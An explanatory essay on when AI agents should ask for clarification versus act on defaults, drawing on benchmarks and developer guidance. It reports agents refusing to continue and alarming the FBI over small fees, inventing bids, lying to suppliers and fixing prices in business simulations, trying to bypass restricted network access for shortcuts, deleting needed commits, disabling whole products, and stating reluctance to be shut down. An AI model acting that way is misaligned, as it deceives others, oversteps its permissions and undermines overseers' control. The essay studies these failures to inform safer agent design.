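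These constructed puzzles differ from an agent's work. Real requests rarely state what they leave out, but each prompt here points out the missing comparison and lists asking among the possible responses, which may encourage models to ask. Each prompt also provides everything needed to work out whether the comparison matters.

### Agents that don't ask when they should

When nobody points out a gap in the instructions, agents seem to have the opposite problem. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 practical tasks with complete instructions and made the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints on what the agent may do vague or missing. They tested five models, each in four harnesses (the software that runs an agent and connects it to tools), in 20,160 total runs.

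When instructions were incomplete, agents in three of the four harnesses asked the user for information or permission in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs. In the fourth, NullClaw, the same models asked in 26.6% of runs. Request rates varied more between harnesses than between models, so an operator may be able to change how often an agent asks without changing the model.

Nobody answered the agents' questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated how the agents would have performed with answers. For each run in which an agent asked a question, they replaced the result with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task.

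| What the instructions lacked | Success rate | Estimated success rate if users had answered |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.5% | – |
| Goal vague | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context vague | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraint vague | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraint missing | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Answers would have helped most when the goal was missing, and hardly at all when a constraint was. Complete instructions led to success about three-quarters of the time, so if the tasks with a missing constraint were typical, the increase from zero to 3.2% implies that agents asked in only about 4% of those runs. Agents were far more likely to ask what they should produce than what they weren't allowed to do. When a constraint was missing, they finished 77.5% of the tasks but kept to the intended limits in only 4.7% of those runs.

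The zero is harsh, because Huang and colleagues scored agents against rules the agents hadn't been given, and an agent can't be expected to ask about every rule that might exist. The estimates are also optimistic, because they are based on the assumption that an answer would restore everything missing from the instructions. Even so, an agent with no goal or no data source has good reason to ask, and in most runs the agent didn't.

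Both sets of results can be right because the tests measure different abilities. In Li and colleagues' puzzles, the missing information is already identified, and the model has to judge whether it matters. In AM-Bench, the agent first has to detect that something is missing. Telling an agent to ask more might help it detect missing goals, but it could also produce more questions about file names.

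Asking more questions doesn't reliably improve a model's work. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), models asked a simulated user questions before starting programming tasks. Performance often levelled off or fell as the number of questions grew, partly because the extra answers gave the model irrelevant material to read. CLARITI, a model trained to ask questions that were relevant to the task and that users could answer, matched GPT-5's performance with an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1.

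How often an agent asks for clarification is a poor measure of its judgement. *CLEAT* (2026) reports a training method whose model asked the user about a vague instruction 85.6% of the time and made the right decision on 84.0% of vague and complete instructions combined. Other methods with similar asking rates made noticeably worse decisions, presumably because they also asked about clear instructions.

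An operator can test for both mistakes using pairs of tasks. For the CSV job, the agent could get the same request for "the orders" with two databases, one that includes drafts and one with only completed orders. With the second database, both readings produce the same file, so the agent doesn't need to ask about drafts. With the first, it should ask, state its assumption, or find an export that suits both readings. Testing only with the first database would reward an agent that always asks.

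### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish guidance on when their models should ask the user, and neither recommends asking whenever the model is unsure. Anthropic's guidance is more specific. *Prompting Claude Fable 5* recommends telling the model to pause only for a destructive or irreversible action, a real change of scope, or input that only the user can provide. These conditions fit the cost rule fairly well. A wrong guess does more harm when the action can't be undone, and when only the user has the information, the agent can't improve its guess by looking further.

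According to the guide, Claude Fable 5 can occasionally stop to ask permission deep into a long session, even when it already has enough to continue. Anthropic suggests reminding unattended agents that the user can't answer and that they should go ahead with reversible actions that follow from the request. The model can also do things nobody requested, such as drafting an email or making backup branches of the code. To prevent this, Anthropic suggests telling it that a user who is only describing a problem wants an assessment, not a fix.

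Anthropic also suggests instructing the model to act once it has enough information, and to recommend one option instead of surveying them all. This should take less of the user's attention, but the wording exempts the model's thinking. An agent could follow the instruction and still use 3,000 thinking tokens on the file name before making a one-line recommendation.

Anthropic also suggests giving the agent a tool that shows the user a message without ending the agent's turn, so that it can state assumptions during a long task. Fable 5 rarely uses this tool unless the instructions explain when to. Otherwise, the agent can state its assumptions in the final summary. Anthropic recommends writing that summary for someone who has seen none of the work, with the result first and then the one or two things the agent needs from them.

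An agent can't always ask all its questions before it starts work. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* describes unknowns that turn up deep in the implementation, where Claude has to act on its best guess of what the author wants. For example, the question of how to store dates may not come up until the export code is half written. This limits what we can learn from studies such as *Asking What Matters*, in which all the questions came before the work began.

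OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) announced a new version of the company's guidance on how its models should behave. The new version gives more attention to working out what the user intends. A new subsection covers how earlier conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of people's preferences, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

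In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new spec with the old one. By his account, a model should use a person's history without generalising too far from it or letting it override the details of a request. If a request is ambiguous, the model should cover all the possibilities where it can, for example by including a status column in an export, and ask for clarification as needed. It should also check with users who might not endorse their request on reflection.

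The Spec warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model can point out that a user might regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't act as if the user has already made the decision it predicts. This is a reason for agents to be careful about inferring preferences. If three files have underscores in their names, that is good evidence for how to name a fourth, but poor evidence that the programmer would want the agent to rename older files to match.

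Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude. He also criticises many of the Spec's new examples for having obvious answers, which don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Most cases on the boundary between asking and acting are difficult. Published guidance also describes only intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models in use don't yet fully reflect the Spec, as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out.

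### Silent defaults and approval without reading

One objection to acting on defaults is that it takes decisions away from users. A single file name hardly matters, but an agent may make hundreds of small choices in a project, and together they can determine how the project is organised. If the agent never mentions these choices, the programmer may end up maintaining code that follows conventions they didn't choose.

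Asking about everything wouldn't necessarily give those decisions back to users, because people stop reading the questions. The best data come from permission prompts, where a coding agent asks to run a particular command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. About 62% of users have at some point switched the prompts off or told the program not to ask again about shell commands.

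A 97% approval rate could mean that 97% of the commands were fine. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through a session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

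The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than people are with real projects. Anthropic also published the results to support replacing most prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The overall refusal rate may therefore be too low, but neither point readily explains why the rate fell as testers saw more prompts.

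That decline lowers the value of asking under the cost rule. A question about deleting `legacy_notes` was worth $50, assuming the programmer would read it and catch the mistake. If the programmer caught it only 17% of the time, the question would be worth $8.50. At 5%, it would be worth $2.50, barely more than the interruption costs. These rates come from a different kind of prompt, so the amounts are only illustrative, but they show how unnecessary questions can reduce the value of necessary ones.

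Users look more closely at some requests than others. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Plans may need more correction than routine commands do, but the difference shows that people don't approve everything automatically, and it suggests putting the choices that matter into one plan. For the CSV job, the plan could specify that the export will contain only completed orders and that `legacy_notes` will stay in place. The programmer can then correct both points at once.

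The objection has little force when the user really has no preference for the agent to override. It is much stronger when the agent wrongly treats a choice as trivial, because users can't object to a choice they never hear about. If the summary had included the name `orders_export.csv`, a programmer who knew about the accountant's script would have spotted the problem immediately. The agent can list such choices in a line or two at the end of the task, so the programmer can check them without approving each one.

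## How to keep small choices from leading to risky actions

An agent that thinks too long about a small choice may find a reason to do something drastic, irreversible or unrequested. If this happens often, defaults would prevent damage as well as save tokens. Experiments support parts of this claim, but no published experiment appears to follow an agent from a trivial choice to a harmful action, or to test whether a default would have stopped it.

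Suppose the agent is choosing a name for the CSV file and looks through the column names for ideas. It finds `legacy_notes` and starts reasoning about what the notes contain.

| Step | In the CSV job | Evidence that longer thinking makes it more likely |
|---|---|---|
| An imagined problem | The notes might include private remarks, which the export would leak | Experiments on very easy questions, for some models |
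| Inflated stakes | The agent treats the possible leak as a legal emergency | Striking cases, but no comparison of short and long thinking |
| More actions considered | It considers disabling the export, writing to the company's lawyers or deleting the column | One model tried shortcuts far more often at high effort |
| An action taken | It deletes the column | A single pair of runs |

### How thinking can create a problem

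The evidence for the first step comes from questions that need almost no thought. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) told models that someone has an apple and an orange, added irrelevant statistics or snippets of code, and asked how many fruits the person has. The answer was always 2. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when it reasoned at length on questions with statistical distractions. With five such distractions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest responses to 30% in its longest. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 changed much less.

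The models tended to use every fact in the prompt, and sometimes considered the simple answer before returning to the distractions. Other questions imitated famous puzzles. One began like the birthday paradox, which concerns the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, but the question was only how many rooms there were. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 recognised the puzzle, tried its complicated solution, and did worse the longer they reasoned.

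An agent that searches a database for facts relevant to a file name could make the same mistake with `legacy_notes`. For Claude Opus 4, the longer reasoning probably caused the errors, because Gema and colleagues set the reasoning budget themselves. But the effect depended on the distractions, since longer reasoning didn't reduce accuracy on ordinary arithmetic tests. The study also used questions with right answers, where a wrong count does no damage.

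### The two-dollar fee

The best-known case of inflated stakes comes from *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a simulation in which agents run a vending machine. Each agent started with $500 and paid a fee of $2 a day. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet assumed that an order had arrived when it was still on its way, so the agent couldn't stock the machine. It also wrongly concluded that ten days without sales would end the business, when only ten days of unpaid fees would.

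The model emailed executives who didn't exist and announced that the business had closed. When the simulation charged the next $2, the model reported an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime" to the FBI, over charges that it counted as $24 in total. It then refused every reminder to continue.

Claude 3.5 Haiku had a similar run. It checked for a delivery once, before the goods arrived, and then accused the supplier of keeping the money. Its deadlines shrank from 30 days to one second, and it demanded $30,926.50 for an order worth $272.50.

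In these runs, a small problem grew into a drastic response, but the runs don't show that long deliberation was responsible. Backlund and Petersson didn't vary the amount of reasoning, and neither Claude model was a reasoning model. The reasoning model o3-mini misread a delivery in the same way in its worst run, but it responded by writing its tool calls as ordinary text, so it did nothing for about 1,300 messages. In all three runs, the agent could have corrected its mistake by checking the inventory again later, while an instruction to stop thinking sooner would have left the false belief in place.

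Recent Claude models run the simulated business far better, and their misconduct looks like calculation rather than panic. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports that the current version covers a simulated year and adds difficulties such as adversarial suppliers. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 reached a record average balance of $11,182 in a competitive run. The model also invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents, and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

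Other models from 2026 have behaved both better and worse. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 dropped most of its predecessors' misconduct. It still fixed prices, but less often than they had. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, by Andon Labs, the company behind the simulation, describes Claude Fable 5 lying to a supplier about a competitor's lower quote. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. All this conduct served the profit that the simulation rewards. None of it began with a trivial choice, so deciding trivial matters faster wouldn't prevent it.

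One measurement from these runs suggests how long thinking could cause mistakes. At max effort, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as at high effort, so the agent's software had to compress its history more than twice as often. Compression can lose details, such as the date of a delivery, and the model may then act on a false belief that the lost detail would have corrected.

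### From a wider search to an action

The study by Sun and colleagues provides the clearest evidence that a higher effort setting changes what an agent tries. GPT-5.6-sol read the existing fix in a project's history on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. After the researchers removed the history and restricted network access, the model tried to find an answer online on 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at xhigh, but the restrictions blocked those attempts.

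A programmer might reasonably read an earlier fix, which is harmless in most real projects. The result matters because the model used this shortcut far more often at high effort and looked for another when the first was gone. Anthropic describes a milder form of this tendency in Claude Fable 5, which can deliberate more than routine work needs at higher effort. It offers a prompt to prevent unrequested tidying and refactoring at those levels. Deleting an apparently unused column would be an example of such tidying.

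There is much less evidence for the last step, from considering an action to taking it. In `sanitize-git-repo`, one of the effort study's tasks, GLM-5.2's maximum-effort run rewrote the repository's history and removed a commit that the task's checks required. Its run at a lower effort setting passed. The failed run had done more verification, but this evidently didn't catch the error.

The result was a risky escalation, though it probably didn't start as one. Anyone cleaning a repository has a reason to look at old commits, so the agent may just have been too thorough. With only one run at each level, the difference could also be due to chance.

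*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) examines the same step in models that only answer questions. On 1,000 harmful prompts, most frontier models rarely produced harmful reasoning, but when they did, they tended to give a harmful answer too rather than recover. Harmful reasoning is therefore a useful warning sign. But the pattern doesn't show that considering an option makes a model take it, because an existing inclination to comply with the prompt may produce both the reasoning and the answer.

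Accounts of agents in use describe drastic actions but don't give enough information to explain them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model sometimes took risky actions in coding and computer use without first asking permission. Willison (2026) relays a story from a team that asked GPT-6 Astra to apply the fixes from a security review. The model switched off every feature of the product, marking each one to be turned on again when the fixes were done. Neither source reports how long the model thought before acting. Astra may have deliberated at length about each feature, or it may have quickly decided that disabling them all would remove the security flaws.

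### Longer reasoning and worse behaviour

Gema and colleagues also tested whether longer reasoning changes models' answers to questions about AI risk. In one question, the model was told that its developers had decided to unplug it after building a better assistant, and was asked whether it was okay with that. Across questions of this kind, Claude Sonnet 4 said it was willing to be turned off 60% of the time with little reasoning and 47% of the time with the most.

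Other models didn't follow this pattern. Willingness to be shut down rose from 72% to 76% for o3 and stayed at about 71% to 72% for DeepSeek-R1. Results on most of the other safety questions were flat or noisy. Sonnet 4's longer reasoning also often included doubts about whether its preference for survival was real or simulated. The finding gives developers a reason to test safety at several reasoning lengths, but picking "not okay" in a survey is not the same as acting to prevent a shutdown.

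Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Hot Mess of AI* whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by acting erratically. They split each model's error into bias, the part that repeats from run to run, and variance, the part that changes. They call the share due to variance error-incoherence. In every task and frontier model they measured, this share grew with the time models spent reasoning and acting.

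Incoherent failures are harder to find by testing than consistent ones. Suppose one agent always deletes old columns and another deletes them in 1% of runs. A single test exposes the first agent. The second has about a 90% chance of deleting nothing in ten tests (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90), so an operator could easily approve it.

The result fits the idea that long trajectories end in odd actions better than the idea that they reveal a hidden plan. But it measures the share of errors that are erratic, not the number. For example, a model might make 100 errors with short reasoning, 40 of them erratic, and 30 errors with long reasoning, 20 of them erratic. Its incoherence would rise from 40% to 67% even though it made half as many erratic errors. Longer reasoning also tends to accompany harder tasks, which could make failures more varied for reasons other than the length of the reasoning.

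### Safety at different effort levels

*RT-Safe* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of safety across effort levels. It tested eight models on guiding an agent through a simulated city where pedestrians and vehicles kept moving while the models reasoned. The agents travelled 36 routes, and the average results in the setting with the most pedestrians and vehicles were as follows.

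| | Default effort | Higher effort |
|---|---|---|
| Trips that reached the destination | 94.1% | 94.8% |
| Trips that did so with no safety event | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Collisions per trip while the model was thinking | 34.3 | 56.1 |
| Collisions per trip while the agent was acting | 6.4 | 5.9 |

Total collisions rose from 40.7 to 62.0 per trip because of delay. Collisions during an action became slightly less common, so there is no sign that extra thought led the models to choose more dangerous moves, but it did make them much slower. Between medium and higher effort, Claude Fable's response time rose from 5.8 to 51.9 seconds, while the distance it gained per decision rose only from 1.69 to 1.88 metres.

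Most of a coding agent's environment doesn't change while it thinks, so the CSV job has few dangers similar to this one. One is that a check can go out of date. The agent might confirm that no program reads `legacy_notes`, spend ten minutes choosing a library, and delete the column just after a colleague has released a report that uses it. An agent should repeat such a check immediately before an irreversible action.

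More thought can also make models safer, particularly when the harm isn't obvious. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), models received harmful requests in fragments that they had to combine. With the shortest prompts, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b behaved safely 72% of the time at low effort, 91% at medium and 92% at high. Across all prompt lengths, the reported overall rate rose from 27.0% at low effort to 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high. Moving from low to medium effort helped more, but moving to high still helped, using more than twice as much reasoning. In most of its unsafe responses to longer prompts at low effort, a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, had combined the fragments but failed to recognise that the result was harmful.

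Training can also direct the extra thought towards rules. In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), OpenAI researchers taught models to recall written safety rules and reason about them before answering. The models became more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's rules) and refused fewer harmless requests. Like the study of fragmented requests, this work concerns what models agree to say rather than which commands they run. Still, an agent considering `legacy_notes` has a similar task: it must connect a column that looks unused with a report it has never seen.

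An agent can do as much damage by acting quickly as by acting slowly. Haiku's dispute with its supplier started with a single check of the inventory, and an agent can delete the column in its first command without overdeliberating. Lowering the effort setting would give an agent less time to imagine problems, but also less time to notice real ones. For safety, an operator has more reason to control which actions the agent can take than how long it thinks.

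### Agents that settle for enough

A theoretical argument for limiting agents is that the highest-scoring action may be an extreme one. If a score measures only part of what people want, an agent that searches hard enough may find an action that scores well by damaging something the score leaves out. *Quantilizers* (Jessica Taylor, 2016) proposes an alternative to choosing the highest-scoring action.

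A quantilizer starts with a base distribution *γ*, which gives the probability that some ordinary actor, such as a typical programmer, would take each action. It ranks the actions by expected utility and keeps the best ones until they account for a share *q* of the total probability. It then draws one of these at random, in proportion to its probability under *γ*.

Suppose the score measures how tidy the database and the export look. Of 1,000 programmers given the CSV job, 1 would delete the `legacy_notes` column and score 10. Another 199 would keep the column in the database but leave it out of the export, and score 9. The other 800 would export every column and score 6.

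| Share kept (*q*) | Average score | Chance of deleting the column |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, which imitates the programmers | 6.6 | 0.1% |
| 20% | 9.0 | 0.5% |
| 1% | 9.1 | 10% |
| 0.1%, which here means taking the top action | 10.0 | 100% |

Keeping the top 20% gets most of the improvement in tidiness and rarely deletes anything. This follows from a general limit. For any harm *c* that can't be negative,

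E[*c*] under the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × E[*c*] under *γ*

because no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was. The designer doesn't have to know what the harm is. If deletion causes an average loss of $50 (a 1% chance of losing $5,000), the programmers' average loss is 5 cents a job. A 20% quantilizer would lose 25 cents, and a maximiser $50.

The limit gives less protection when risky actions are more common in the base distribution. If 5% of programmers would delete the column, the 20% quantilizer would delete it a quarter of the time. Even a 0.5% chance of deletion per job would mean about five deletions a day for a company that runs 1,000 of these jobs daily. The factors also multiply if an agent quantilizes each step of a task separately, so at 20%, a plan that needs three unusual steps could become up to 125 times as likely.

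A satisficer has no such limit. Stuart Armstrong made this objection in a 2011 blog post, *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. Suppose an agent needs an expected score of at least 8 and can rewrite itself or build another agent. It could reach 8 by building an agent that maximizes its score. Nothing in the satisficer's goal counts against this, and it may be the easiest way to meet the standard. The new agent then deletes the column to get a 10.

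A simpler version of the objection involves only deleting the column. This scores 10, which is also above the threshold of 8, so a satisficer has no reason to reject it if it comes up first. Satisficing is safe for file names because every acceptable name is harmless. When some ways of reaching a good result do damage, the standard also has to cover the method, for example by requiring that the export leave existing data unchanged.

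Both arguments concern idealised agents, whereas current models don't rank every action by an explicit utility or draw from a written distribution of ordinary behaviour. The closest common practice is to generate several plans and carry out the one that scores best. If a destructive plan appears in 0.1% of drafts, choosing the best of five will select it at most 0.5% of the time, which is the same limit as for a 20% quantilizer. This works only if the software compares the plans before running any of them. Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee a similar limit, because it can make a rare action common if that action keeps scoring well.

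A more ordinary version of Armstrong's objection applies to agents that delegate. Anthropic notes that Fable 5 hands work to subagents, or helper agents, more readily than earlier models did. A main agent with careful instructions could tell a subagent only to make the table as tidy as possible. The main agent should therefore pass on its restrictions along with the goal.

### Act on what can be undone, and confirm the rest

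In developer guidance, whether a model should ask before acting depends on the action's consequences, not on how long the model reasoned about it. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic suggests a prompt that encourages local, reversible actions, such as editing files and running tests. Under the same prompt, the model should ask the user before doing anything destructive, hard to reverse or visible to other people, such as dropping database tables, overwriting shared code history or sending messages.

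This rule would interrupt the escalation at its last step, whatever caused the earlier ones. The agent doesn't need to recognise that it is overthinking or estimate the stakes correctly. The rule would rarely affect trivial choices, since nearly all of them are local and easy to undo.

| Action in the CSV job | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| Name the file, if nothing outside the project uses it yet | Act |
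| Try a library in a working copy of the project | Act |
| Leave `legacy_notes` out of the export | Act, and mention it in the summary |
| Push the code to a shared repository | Confirm, unless the request covered it |
| Email colleagues to ask who uses `legacy_notes` | Confirm |
| Delete `legacy_notes` | Leave the column alone, or confirm if the task requires deletion |

The programmer asked only for an export, so under the rule for when to ask, the agent should leave the column in the database without asking about it. If the notes might contain private remarks, the agent can prevent a leak by leaving them out of the file, and the programmer can add them back later. This produces the tidy result that 199 of the 1,000 programmers chose, with no risk to the data.

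If the programmer had asked for a cleanup of unused columns, the agent would have to ask before deleting this one. Anthropic also advises telling Fable 5 to check that the evidence supports the specific action before it runs any command that deletes something or changes a system's state. Searching the application alone doesn't provide enough evidence for deletion, because other programs may read the column. The agent should also back up the data and test that the backup can be restored, which makes the deletion much easier to undo.

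A prompt only guides the model. Anthropic makes this point about a prompt for agents that handle payments, and recommends that a person approve each call to a tool that can move money. An operator can protect a database more simply, by giving the agent an account that can read the orders but can't alter the table. The command to delete the column will then fail, however long the agent thought about it.

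A failed command can also lead an agent to escalate. In its prompt for Opus 4.6, Anthropic tells the model not to respond to obstacles by using destructive actions as a shortcut or bypassing safety checks. When the database rejects the deletion, the agent should report that it lacks permission and finish the export, without searching the project's files for an administrator's password.
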